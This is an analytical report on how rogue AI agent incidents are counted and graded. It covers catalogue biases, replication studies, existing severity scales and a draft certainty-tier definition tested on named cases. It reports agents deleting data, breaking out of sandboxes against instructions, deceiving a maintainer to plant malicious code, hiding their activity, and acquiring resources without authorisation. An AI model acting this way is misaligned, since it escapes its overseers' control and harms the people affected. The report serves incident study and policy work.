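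Such reversals happen. Wang and colleagues found a headline about an AI agent that had supposedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Other reports remain in dispute. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service as the work of its coding agent Kiro, while Amazon blames misconfigured access controls. With certainty tiers, an analyst could keep the Kiro report as a suspected case until someone published the logs, but an analyst keeping a single total has to either include or exclude it.

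### One episode in three entries, 300 incidents in one

The three OECD entries on the DseWiki episode disagree about more than its date.

| | OECD, "Evade Detection" | OECD, "Covert Coordination" | OECD, "Unauthorized Takeover" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 15,000 edits | Over 15,000 edits | More than 18,000 messages |
| Who was affected | General public | General public | Business |
| Type of harm | Reputational | Reputational | Reputational, economic or property |

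Someone charting harm by type would count this episode as reputational three times and economic once.

The OECD monitor also makes the opposite error of recording many incidents as one. Its entry on the Observatory's July figures, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, counts more than 300 incidents as a single incident. The software's explanation lists injury to people through cyberattacks among the harms, although the Observatory considers most of its cases minor. One entry on the monitor can therefore represent a third of an event or several hundred events.

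Duplicates distort a trend if the average number of entries per event changes from year to year. It probably will, because a famous event produces more articles over more weeks, which gives the software more chances to treat a late article as a new event. Suppose there are 100 events a year, with an average of 1.1 entries each at first and 1.5 after press interest grows. The count rises 36%, from 110 to 150, with no additional events. An analyst could correct for this by taking a random sample of entries from each year and finding out how many separate events they describe.

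By early October 2026 the monitor held about 18,100 incidents and hazards. The OECD notes that although incidents seem to receive more attention, they have fallen as a share of all AI news. Unlike a raw count, this share has a denominator, but the denominator is the number of AI news articles. If journalists wrote twice as much about AI companies' stock prices, the share would fall even if no agent had become safer.

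The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, added 148 incidents in the three months to the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), fewer than the Observatory recorded in June alone. Projects that build on an existing catalogue also miss the incidents it missed. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), for example, describes software that classifies the database's reports under five taxonomies.

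### Checking reports one by one

Wang and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, took a slower approach that they call ROGUE-AI. Their AI agents searched the web for incidents in which an agent's action had caused harm or helped an attacker. They found 253, all first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. For each incident, another agent looked beyond the news story for the most detailed source available, such as a company's own analysis, a security advisory or the victim's account.

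| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Confirmed after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 | 1% |
| Not confirmed | 7 | 3% |

Only nine of the 253 reports failed, which suggests that published reports of agent incidents are seldom invented. The figure doesn't apply to the Observatory's posts, because several people have usually handled a story before it reaches the press or a security advisory. The 76 corrections are more worrying for anyone counting incidents, because most concerned a number, a date or the name of a model, which analysts need to identify trends or compare developers.

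Two language models from different companies then labelled each incident by its cause, the type of harm and whether an attacker was involved. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.65 on whether the agent's own decision caused the harm to 0.88 on the type of attacker. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

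Correcting for chance lowers the agreement score a lot when one answer is common. When a third model relabelled 72 incidents without seeing the earlier labels, it agreed with them on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases, or 92%. But most of the 72 incidents had no attacker, so two labellers guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about three quarters of the time, and the kappa was therefore only 0.68.

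The two labellers disagreed on at least one question in 134 incidents, more than half. The third model settled most of these disagreements. A human author read a random sample of 30 incidents and agreed with the final labels for attacker and cause in every one. The labellers agreed least on whether the agent decided on the harmful act, which is the question that matters most for counting rogue agents.

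The labels also show that a single total can combine different kinds of incident. Of the 199 incidents that qualified for testing, only 72 (36%) had caused harm in ordinary use, while 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on a commercial product, 28 came from developers' own evaluations, and 10 came from reports about attackers' campaigns. The total would therefore rise if researchers demonstrated more attacks, even if harm in ordinary use did not increase.

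### Trying to make the incident happen again

Wang and colleagues next rebuilt 96 of the incidents on isolated computers, in 108 versions. Each rebuild, or replication, has a twin that lacks only the suspected cause. For the Replit deletion, the suspected cause was a set of software tests that used the live database. In the twin, the tests use a temporary one. The researchers ran agents in both versions and compared how often harm occurred:

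effect of the cause = harm rate with the cause − harm rate without it

Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the suspected cause and in at most 1% without it. In the first round, however, 51 of the 108 replications (47%) produced no harm with any of the five. The researchers then reproduced the harm in 23 of the 51 by using older or weaker models and in 16 more by adjusting the setup, but never in the remaining 12. The published success rate of 89% includes these later attempts, so it depends partly on how hard the researchers tried.

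Whether an incident repeats also depends on which model builds the replication. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions gave the same result for only 6.

A successful replication shows that the suspected cause can produce the harm, just as the self-copying tests show that a model can copy itself, but it is only weak evidence that a particular report is true. Someone could invent a story about an agent that deleted a database, and the story would still replicate. A true report can also fail to replicate because it leaves out the conversation that led to the harmful command. Even 15 sessions without harm are compatible with a true rate of harm of up to 20%. For grading a sighting, the first step, checking the report against a company's records or the victim's account, is far more useful than the second step, replication.

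### Reporting delay

Australian officials began investigating in September 2026 how an OpenAI agent had gained access to the government's health portals, one of which holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The access reportedly took place in June, so the incident falls in September on a chart by date of report and in June on a chart by date of event. A chart by date of event drawn in July would have left it out, because almost nobody knew about it then.

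Charts by date of event therefore tend to fall at the end, even when nothing has improved. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month. People report 40 of them in the same month, 30 in the next, 20 in the one after that and 10 in the third month after the event. (Again, the numbers are invented.) At the end of September, the two charts would look like this:

| Month | By date of event, as known in September | By date of report |
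|---|---|---|
| June | 100 | 100 |
| July | 90 | 100 |
| August | 70 | 100 |
| September | 40 | 100 |

Incidents seem to have dropped by 60% since June, although the true number hasn't changed. An analyst who knows the usual reporting delays can correct for them by dividing each month's count by the share of incidents reported so far. For September, 40 divided by 0.4 gives 100, the same as in June. The CDC made a similar adjustment for late reports of AIDS.

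The correction works only if delays stay roughly the same, and for AI agents they probably don't. If developers search old logs after a scandal, as volunteers searched old web pages in September, the usual delays no longer apply to the months before the search. Some incidents will never surface, and dividing by the share reported so far can't account for them.

Wang and colleagues sort incidents by the date of the first report, so the increase from 63 qualifying incidents in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026 is an increase in reports. Their searches may also have found recent stories more easily than old ones. Publishing both the date each incident occurred and the date it was first reported would let readers chart the incidents by either date.

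### Which part of the rise is supported?

The number of incidents that the Observatory counts is the product of four things:

incidents counted = agent sessions × share of sessions with misbehaviour × share of those that users post with evidence × share of those posts that the method counts

This leaves out look-alikes, which would add to the total. If each of the four factors rose by about 49%, the count would rise 4.9-fold. Misbehaviour per session would then have grown by about half, which would be worrying but much smaller than the headline increase.

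There is good evidence that X users posted many more well-documented complaints about AI agents in early 2026 than in the previous autumn. The increase is large, it exceeds the growth in general discussion, and the researchers applied one scoring method throughout. Wang and colleagues' catalogue also grew, mainly through incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. The two projects cover some of the same events, so the catalogue's growth is only partly independent support.

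More use of agents very likely explains part of the rise, since many new ones came out during those months. The rise would still matter even if the agents themselves were no worse, because more people would be losing files and money. Reporting habits could also have contributed. According to Eastern Eye, most of this year's reports came from software developers, a group that quickly learns from others on X what is worth posting. A change of method can't explain the rise up to March, but it could explain some of the difference between March and July.

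A higher rate of misbehaviour per session is the least certain part. The best evidence comes from running different models through the same situations, which holds use, reporting and method constant. Wang and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of their replications, and it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63. The newer model's 95% interval is 9% to 18%, so it may be no better than the best of the five, but these results don't suggest that it is worse.

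That comparison is also incomplete, because the situations stay fixed while people give agents longer tasks and wider permissions. Developers could help by publishing how many agent sessions they run each month, ideally broken down by the kind of access the agent has. Dividing the Observatory's count by that number still wouldn't give a true rate, because most incidents go unreported, but a rise in the ratio would be much harder to attribute to growing use.

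## Existing scales for AI agent incidents: severity rather than certainty

The Observatory's score for a post rises with both the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour. Most classification schemes published by other organisations grade how far an AI agent went, how much damage followed or how urgently someone should respond, and few record how strong the evidence is.

### METR's scores for overreach and deception

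METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It listed 44 in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

METR scores each incident for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down.

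A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably. In seven of the incidents, Opus 4.7 was grading its own conduct. A second grader from another company would show whether this affected the scores.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But METR can list only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would probably have missed an agent that wiped its logs. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

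METR also compares the incidents with a minimal rogue deployment, roughly, agents running without the permission of the people responsible for them. Some incidents were nearly as severe as the actions needed to set one up. These agents appear far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. A high score therefore means that an agent did something nearly as serious as starting a rogue deployment, not that it started one.

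The evidence behind the scores varies a lot. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Many of the public documents give little detail, but an incident with only a short public description can get the same pair of scores as one with a full transcript.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

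The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of approaching threats. The institute, a US think tank, lists seven indicators, which are kinds of behaviour that could signal a loss of control:

- scheming
- manipulation of people
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal
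- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

An indicator becomes an "indication" once someone has documented it in practice. This distinction is about evidence, but it has only two values, so it does not separate thin from thorough documentation.

Self-preservation overlaps with persistence, because it includes avoiding shutdown. Unauthorised acquisition of resources is much broader than self-funding, because it includes gaining extra permissions or using a restricted service. ROME's mining and the stolen credentials at Hugging Face would both count as unauthorised acquisition, although neither paid for an agent's running costs.

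The institute uses the indications to set a warning level:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with consistent patterns across different deployments |
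| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Failed controls, corrections that do not work, and large-scale harm with few ways to contain it |

Most of these levels describe the state of the world and not a particular incident. Level 0 may also mean that nobody was looking.

### Why the summer's incidents were at Level 2

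The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applies the levels to three disclosures from July and August, including one about the attack on Hugging Face.

Another is Anthropic's report that Claude models had reached the systems of three organisations from a test environment that mistakenly had internet access. In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a software package that did not exist. It published a package, which ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. The model tried and failed to get money for a phone number to register the account it needed. Getting the money would not have made it self-funding, because Anthropic's test was still supplying the computing power.

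The third disclosure came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had allowed its test agents to use the internet and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer recognised the attempt and refused.

The Institute for Security and Technology chose Level 2 because the behaviour had spread from tests to real systems and because the incidents shared one indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources.

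The same facts could support other levels. All the agents were taking part in tests, which suggests Level 1, although the systems they reached were real. Similar incidents at several organisations sound like Level 3. The institute also found three indicators in the AISI case (resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), which is one of the signs of Level 4. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes what looks like another sign, in which the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless after someone pointed out that the code contained malware.

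The summary of the levels separates Level 4's four signs with semicolons and does not specify whether a case must show all of them or only one. If all four are required, Level 2 is defensible for the AISI case, since AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but if one is enough, the case belongs at Level 4. Marking each sign with an N or an O, as in CSTE's notation, would make the requirement clear.

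The institute also asked what instructions the test prompts contained, because badly written ones could explain some of the behaviour. The answer could change how an analyst interprets an incident, but the warning level has no place to record that the question is still open.

### Apollo's three degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) classifies outcomes mainly by how much damage follows. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them. It compared the scenarios by severity, which combines the number of people affected with the degree of harm, and by persistence. Apollo uses "persistence" for the difficulty of interrupting the harm, which is different from an agent's ability to keep running. The comparison produced three degrees:

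- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control means human extinction.

The agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 all appear to be deviations, the lowest of Apollo's degrees. A rogue agent that did little harm would also be a deviation, as would a coding assistant that lied about saving a file. The degrees help policymakers distinguish minor failures from national emergencies, as Apollo intended, but they are of little use for counting rogue agents because nearly every case would fall in the lowest one.

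Apollo uses the term "state of vulnerability" for danger that precedes harm. Society is in this state when at least one AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause bounded or strict loss of control. A very capable rogue agent could create this state before hurting anyone.

### Sourbut's four types of rogue activity

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut (2026) distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He thinks the first two have already happened and the other two are hypothetical, though perhaps close.

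These are kinds of activity, not steps on a scale, and one incident can involve more than one of them. The summer's incidents would look roughly like this:

| Incident | How the agents reached the internet | Broke out | Broke in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Through a flaw in their sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's three incidents | By a configuration mistake | No | Yes |
| AISI's open-source case | With permission | No | Tried, by deceiving a maintainer |

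The distinction is useful for prevention. A stronger sandbox might have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, but it would have made no difference in AISI's test, where the agents had permission to be online.

Full escape is the closest of Sourbut's types to a rogue AI agent. Whether it is still hypothetical depends on how much evidence an observer requires, since some would accept an unexplained sighting as proof that it had happened and others would want a developer's logs.

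### An escalation procedure and its test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ask which incidents need an international response. Their procedure has eight steps:

| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident are the assessors? |
| 2 | Does an existing rule exclude it, for example because it is military? |
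| 3 | Did AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4 | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together. |
| 5 | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic? |
| 6 | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
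| 8 | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems share? |

The three possible outcomes are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) and "discard" (no international response is necessary). A yes at step 3 leads to escalation even if no harm has occurred. Severe harm also leads to escalation if it spreads across borders.

The researchers worked through ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence had been available at the time. They rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer had the highest score in the Observatory's data but received only an alert. So did the exposure of a Moltbook database containing 1.5 million access tokens, because the known harm was small but the potential harm was large.

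Gomez and colleagues also examined the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Both laws mostly require harm before an incident becomes reportable. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A developer that detects the theft may never learn what happened next, and the victims of any resulting harm may not know which model was involved.

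The researchers call the result under-detection. Some incidents would be discovered late, after someone connected the harm to its cause, and others never would be. They propose that a narrow set of events should trigger a report immediately, as a single case of smallpox does under WHO's rules. They found only one such trigger in SB 53, which covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls.

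The argument applies directly to rogue agents, which may do no obvious damage for months. The test is less convincing than the argument, because the researchers applied their own procedure to only ten incidents and acknowledge that other assessors might have judged them differently. They also had no independent verdict on which incidents deserved escalation, so the test shows how a case can be missed but not how often.

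### A grave but doubtful report and a minor but proven one

One of the three discarded incidents was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. If an AI system supplied important knowledge, this was one of the most serious incidents on the list.

The procedure also discards a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, because the researchers concluded that AI was not part of the causal chain. The "discard" category therefore includes both incidents that AI did not cause and incidents where nobody knows whether it did. WHO kept unresolved SARS patients in the suspect tier, and a similar tier would make the ricin report easy to find again if investigators published new evidence.

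OpenAI's account of a minor incident is much better evidence. The company had told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the model instead spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could open a public pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub. As with the wiki, the developer's own admission is strong evidence, and the known consequences were trivial.

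| | Doubtful | Proven |
|---|---|---|
| Grave | AI's alleged role in the ricin plot | Hugging Face attack |
| Minor | A lone screenshot of an agent that lied about saving a file | The pull request on GitHub |

The pull request also shows that severity has more than one meaning. It caused little harm, but the model deliberately broke out of a sandbox, so the incident could score fairly high for overreach on METR's scale.

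### What goes wrong when one scale carries both

Suppose an analyst rates severity from 0 to 10 and multiplies it by the probability that the report is true:

combined score = severity × probability

The invented examples below show three problems.

| Situation | Severity | Probability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave, doubtful report | 9 | 33% | 3 |
| Minor, proven report | 3 | 100% | 3 |
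| Agent that hides badly | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| Agent that hides well | 8 | 30% | 2.4 |
| Typical incident, before developers publish logs | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Typical incident, after developers publish logs | 4 | 100% | 4 |

The first two reports have the same score, but the grave one calls for an urgent investigation and the minor one for a repair.

An agent that conceals its actions is more dangerous but leaves weaker evidence, so a score that combines severity with certainty can fall as the agent's behaviour gets worse. METR avoids this by scoring deception as part of severity, though only for incidents that someone has already found.

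In the last pair, the average score doubles because developers released better records, even though the incidents are no worse. A reader would wrongly conclude that incidents were becoming more severe.

Combining severity and certainty can still be sensible when deciding what to do. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. But readers can't recover the two judgements if an agency publishes only the combined number, whereas they can multiply the two themselves if it publishes both.

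### Grades of certainty already in use

None of these classifications sorts AI agents into suspected, probable and confirmed cases. The nearest equivalent is the confidence level at step 1 of the escalation procedure. Gomez and colleagues based it partly on the AI Incident Database, whose editors use modifiers to mark how certain a causal claim is.

Those grades concern whether AI caused the harm, which may be the easier question for a rogue agent. Investigators could prove from server logs that an agent broke into a company and still not know whether a person was directing it. A full set of certainty tiers would have to cover both questions.

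The volunteer group Swarmchasers also uses an informal grade, describing the agent activity it has found as "likely". Axios gives no criteria for the word, so another group could use it for much weaker evidence.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a system for disclosing incidents, along with six more examples of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express article *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. A developer with complete logs can often confirm an incident before announcing it, so its disclosures may contain few suspected cases. To report more suspected cases, OpenAI would also have to publish alerts it had not yet explained.

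## A draft three-tier definition, tested on the cases

The definition below sorts AI agents by how certain the evidence is, in the form epidemiologists use for diseases. It is an original illustration, and no government, company or research group has adopted it.

- One case is one group of agents under common control. A copy, a message, an account name or a website is not a case of its own.
- A suspected case shows signs of autonomy and has no known operator.
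- A probable case shows signs of autonomy, and a search for its operator has failed. In addition, records other than the agent's own words show self-funding or persistence, or a technical link ties the agent to a confirmed case.
- A confirmed case shows autonomy, self-funding and persistence in primary records. The records also exclude an operator, and a second body has checked them.
- A report is not a case if an operator directs the agent or can stop it. If the agent went beyond what that operator allowed, it belongs in a separate count of unauthorised agent activity.

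### Terms that graders would need

An operator is known once it acknowledges the agent or primary records link it to the agent. It stays an operator only while it directs the agent or can stop it, but it doesn't have to know the agent is running. Hosting companies and model providers that could cut the agent off are not operators unless they also launched it.

Agents without an operator are under common control if they share a wallet, access keys, servers or a coordinating agent. A copy that no longer shares any of these becomes a new case. Unauthorised agent activity needs a narrower unit: the group of agents that an operator launched for the same test or task, plus any others that exchanged messages with them. "Common control" could merge everything one company does into a single incident. For example, OpenAI ran both the Hugging Face attackers and the wiki agents.

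Primary records are logs, payment records and disk copies from the systems involved. For a probable case, a security company's published summary of such records is enough. Self-funding must cover at least one month of computing power. To count as persistent, an agent must keep running after a documented attempt to remove it or after the loss of its first host. A technical link is a shared key, wallet or server, and similar names or phrases do not qualify.

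The search for an operator consists of four checks:

- who rents the machine
- who pays for it
- whether the developer of the apparent model recognises the activity in its logs
- whether instructions or configuration files point to a person

A company that does not answer leaves its check undone, and the case stays suspected.

In CSTE's notation, the tiers look like this:

| Criterion | Suspected | Probable, by record | Probable, by link | Confirmed |
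|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of autonomy | N | N | N | |
| No known operator | N | | | |
| Completed search found no operator | | N | N | |
| Self-funding in records other than the agent's words | | O | | |
| Persistence in records other than the agent's words | | O | | |
| Technical link to a confirmed case | | | N | |
| Autonomy in primary records | | | | N |
| Self-funding in primary records | | | | N |
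| Persistence in primary records | | | | N |
| Primary records exclude an operator | | | | N |
| A second body has checked the records | | | | N |

No criterion is sufficient on its own, so none is marked S. Self-funding and persistence must be in the same category, because under CSTE's rules a probable case would otherwise need both.

The table also shows some weaknesses in the definition. "No known operator" is true of any report that nobody has looked into, so the suspected tier depends almost entirely on signs of autonomy. The link column is unusable until someone confirms a first case. An abandoned agent that pays its own bills cannot rise above probable until its first host fails or someone tries to remove it. If the first attempt to remove it succeeds, it stays probable permanently, even if no operator was in control.

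### Which traces can outsiders observe?

Whether investigators can apply the draft depends on which traces they can obtain. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *Signals in the Noise*, for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact. Over twelve weeks they reviewed literature on open-source investigation, cyber threats, AI safety and technology governance, and interviewed 14 unnamed practitioners. They then rated 12 traces on feasibility, which is how reliably an analyst could detect the trace given that agents may hide it, and on detection value, which is how much the trace would reveal.

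Seven of the traces bear on the draft's criteria. The last column is not part of the study.

| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value | Use in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of disobedient or manipulative behaviour | High | High | Signs of autonomy |
| Far more work than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High | Signs of autonomy |
| Network traffic to the companies that run leading models | Medium | High | Shows that a model is involved |
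| Unexpected connections, or copies on other machines | Low from open sources, high with regulatory access | High | Persistence, technical link |
| Habits such as a preferred cloud provider or domain name | Medium | Medium | A lead to follow up |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium | Signs of autonomy |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low | Very little |

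Bollinger and colleagues call the ratings working assessments, and parts of them draw on few interviews, with four informing the chapter on infrastructure and three the chapter on behaviour. The ratings are also not fully consistent. The behaviour chapter gives activity patterns of the last kind a low feasibility rating because agents can easily imitate human timing.

One interviewee called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", because only a few companies can run the most capable models and an agent that relies on one of these models must keep contacting its provider. But ordinary software developers produce the same traffic all day, so contact with a model provider, like living in Hong Kong during SARS, is too common among non-cases to identify a case.

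All three experts on behaviour favoured excessive thoroughness as a sign. One described an attacker who disguises an entire codebase when a person would have disguised one function. Such thoroughness may help distinguish an AI agent from a human at a keyboard, but it is less useful for distinguishing a rogue agent from one that a person has set to work and left alone, because both can be this thorough.

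None of the 12 traces shows self-funding directly, and the researchers name agents' finances as a priority for further study. They estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens (fragments of text) a day for about $75. That is about $2,250 over a 30-day billing period, an amount investigators could look for in a suspected agent's wallet. No trace rules out an operator either. Open sources can therefore support a suspected case and occasionally a probable one, but confirmation requires records that someone has to hand over. An agent running on its owner's own hardware with a downloaded model may leave almost nothing for outsiders to find.

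Bollinger and colleagues wrote that they had not validated their methods against real incidents "because none have been confirmed". They published this on 23 June 2026, a day after the mass posting on DseWiki stopped and two weeks before OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The statement accurately described what outsiders knew, but they did not specify what confirmation would have required.

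The study also uses a wider idea of loss of control, which includes an authorised agent that gradually drifts from its institution's aims. The study treats this drift as the more urgent problem because current systems are already capable of it. Under the draft, such an agent is not a case as long as the institution can switch it off, no matter how much the institution has come to depend on it.

### Grades for the five cases

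| Case | Autonomy | Self-funding or persistence | Operator | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | In primary records | Not shown | OpenAI | Not a case; unauthorised agent activity |
| DseWiki | In public traces | Not shown | OpenAI | Not a case; unauthorised agent activity |
| Unattributed sites | Varies by site | Not shown | Unknown | Suspected, where there are signs of autonomy |
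| Skynet | Requested in a prompt, never observed | A design goal only | Unidentified people | Not a case |
| ROME | In the developers' account of their logs | Not shown | ROME's developers | Not a case; unauthorised agent activity |

The Hugging Face attack has the best evidence of the five cases. The agents' transcripts show that they acted autonomously, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a second check, in which OpenAI and an outside team from METR and Redwood Research investigated in parallel. But OpenAI launched the agents, supplied their computing power and could have stopped them, so the evidence makes it more certain that they were not rogue. The grade would change if a log showed one of the agents still working after OpenAI had ended its runs, on a machine and a model beyond OpenAI's control. That would be at least a probable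 case once the four checks found no other operator.

DseWiki's grade would have changed within days. When the researchers published on 4 September, the agents' backup pages were a sign of autonomy and OpenAI had not acknowledged them, so the episode would have counted as a suspected case. OpenAI's confirmation by 7 September would have taken it out of the rogue count. It would return if OpenAI's logs showed that the edits of 1 and 2 July came from agents that had survived an attempt to shut them down and that OpenAI could no longer stop.

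Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) notes that agents used the word "swarm" for themselves in three posts. This self-description is not evidence that they form one group, but the answers they exchanged are, so the whole episode counts as one incident.

An unattributed site whose posts directly match the wiki's probably belongs to the same incident, but the match doesn't make it a probable rogue case. The wiki agents had an operator, and the match suggests that this site's agents had the same one. A site with a few posts and no sign that the writer was reacting to anything fits no tier, though volunteers should keep the record. The other unattributed sites are suspected cases, but Axios' figure of at least 14 sites doesn't mean 14 cases, since one group may have used several sites.

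*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) considers 30,000 scans potential agent activity. The same problem arises with these scans, which run from November 2025 to September 2026. The researchers link at least some of them to swarms already attributed to OpenAI, and they mark evidence as higher or moderate confidence, a rare example of grading by certainty. But the labels appear to concern whether agents made the scans, so a grader would still have to check whether anyone was directing those agents. Cloud customer records could settle that for the unlinked scans. If all four checks found nobody directing the agents, and payment records showed an agent buying its own computing power, the grade would rise to probable.

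The Amap agents would have been a suspected case until Tencent acknowledged them. They also test what the definition counts as one incident. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) reports no evidence that the agents collaborated, but they seemed to share inputs and ran their code in a sandbox on Tencent's cloud. They form one group because one operator launched them for the same kind of task, so the attempts to get data, which NDTV puts at more than 2,600, are one incident.

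The prompt captured in the Skynet campaign is evidence of an operator. Help Net Security reports that the prompt cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to the operator and presented refusal as betrayal. To change the grade, investigators would need a log of a real agent finding its next model by itself, and evidence that the people behind it had lost control. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the mining script was built to erase logs, so some may no longer exist.

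ROME's grade could rise or fall. If its developers published the agent's commands and these showed a miner hidden in a software package, the episode would be ordinary malware and would be dropped from the unauthorised count too. If investigators found a copy of ROME running at the outside address, with mined coins paying for its server and nobody in control, the episode would become a probable case. For now, the grade depends on the developers' account, which no other organisation is known to have checked.

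None of the five cases is probable or confirmed, but the classifications depend partly on whether the definition requires an operator to know that its agent is running. If the draft required this, the Hugging Face attackers would have been a suspected case throughout the attack, because OpenAI discovered it six days after it ended. DseWiki might also have been a suspected case, depending on when OpenAI learned of it. The requirement would therefore add one or two suspected cases.

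### Ten true cases a month

Look-alikes are likely to become more common, because directing an agent now takes very little effort. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave AI agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours and cost roughly $50. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the hacker through an exposed control program. If he hadn't, each victim might have found signs of autonomy in its logs and no known operator, which is all the suspected tier requires.

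Suppose that 10 true cases occur every month and investigators receive reports of them all, while look-alikes rise from 1,000 a month to 3,000. A strict definition has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.9%, and a loose one has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. These numbers are invented. Each cell is the sum of the true cases counted and the look-alikes counted by mistake.

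| Look-alikes in the month | Strict definition | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 9 + 20 = 29 |
| 2,000 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 9 + 40 = 49 |
| 3,000 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 9 + 60 = 69 |

The strict count rises by a third, from 6 to 8, and the loose count more than doubles, although the number of rogue agents never changes. The strict count would also vary by about two from month to month through chance alone, so this rise is weak evidence of a real increase. If an agency switches from the strict definition to the loose one during this period, its published figure goes from 6 to 69. Adding suspected cases to a headline figure that used to cover only confirmed ones could have a similar effect.

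Grading the last month's reports under both definitions would reveal the change in definition, because the strict one still gives 8. However, a conversion factor calculated from the first month would turn that 8 into about 39 instead of 69.

An analyst who knew the error rates and the number of look-alikes could recover the truth:

true cases = (count − look-alikes × (1 − specificity)) / sensitivity

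For the last loose count, the estimate is (69 − 60) / 0.9 = 10. If the analyst assumes a specificity of 97.7% instead of 98%, the estimate falls to zero, and at 98.3% it rises to 20. The strict count can be wrong for the same reason, but by less. With an assumed specificity of 99.85%, it gives 7 true cases. Nobody knows the specificity of any definition of rogue agents to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

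### Can anyone test the draft?

SARS researchers could check their criteria against late antibody tests, but there is no such reference standard for rogue agents. A critic could fairly say that the draft's tiers look scientific even though their error rates are unknown.

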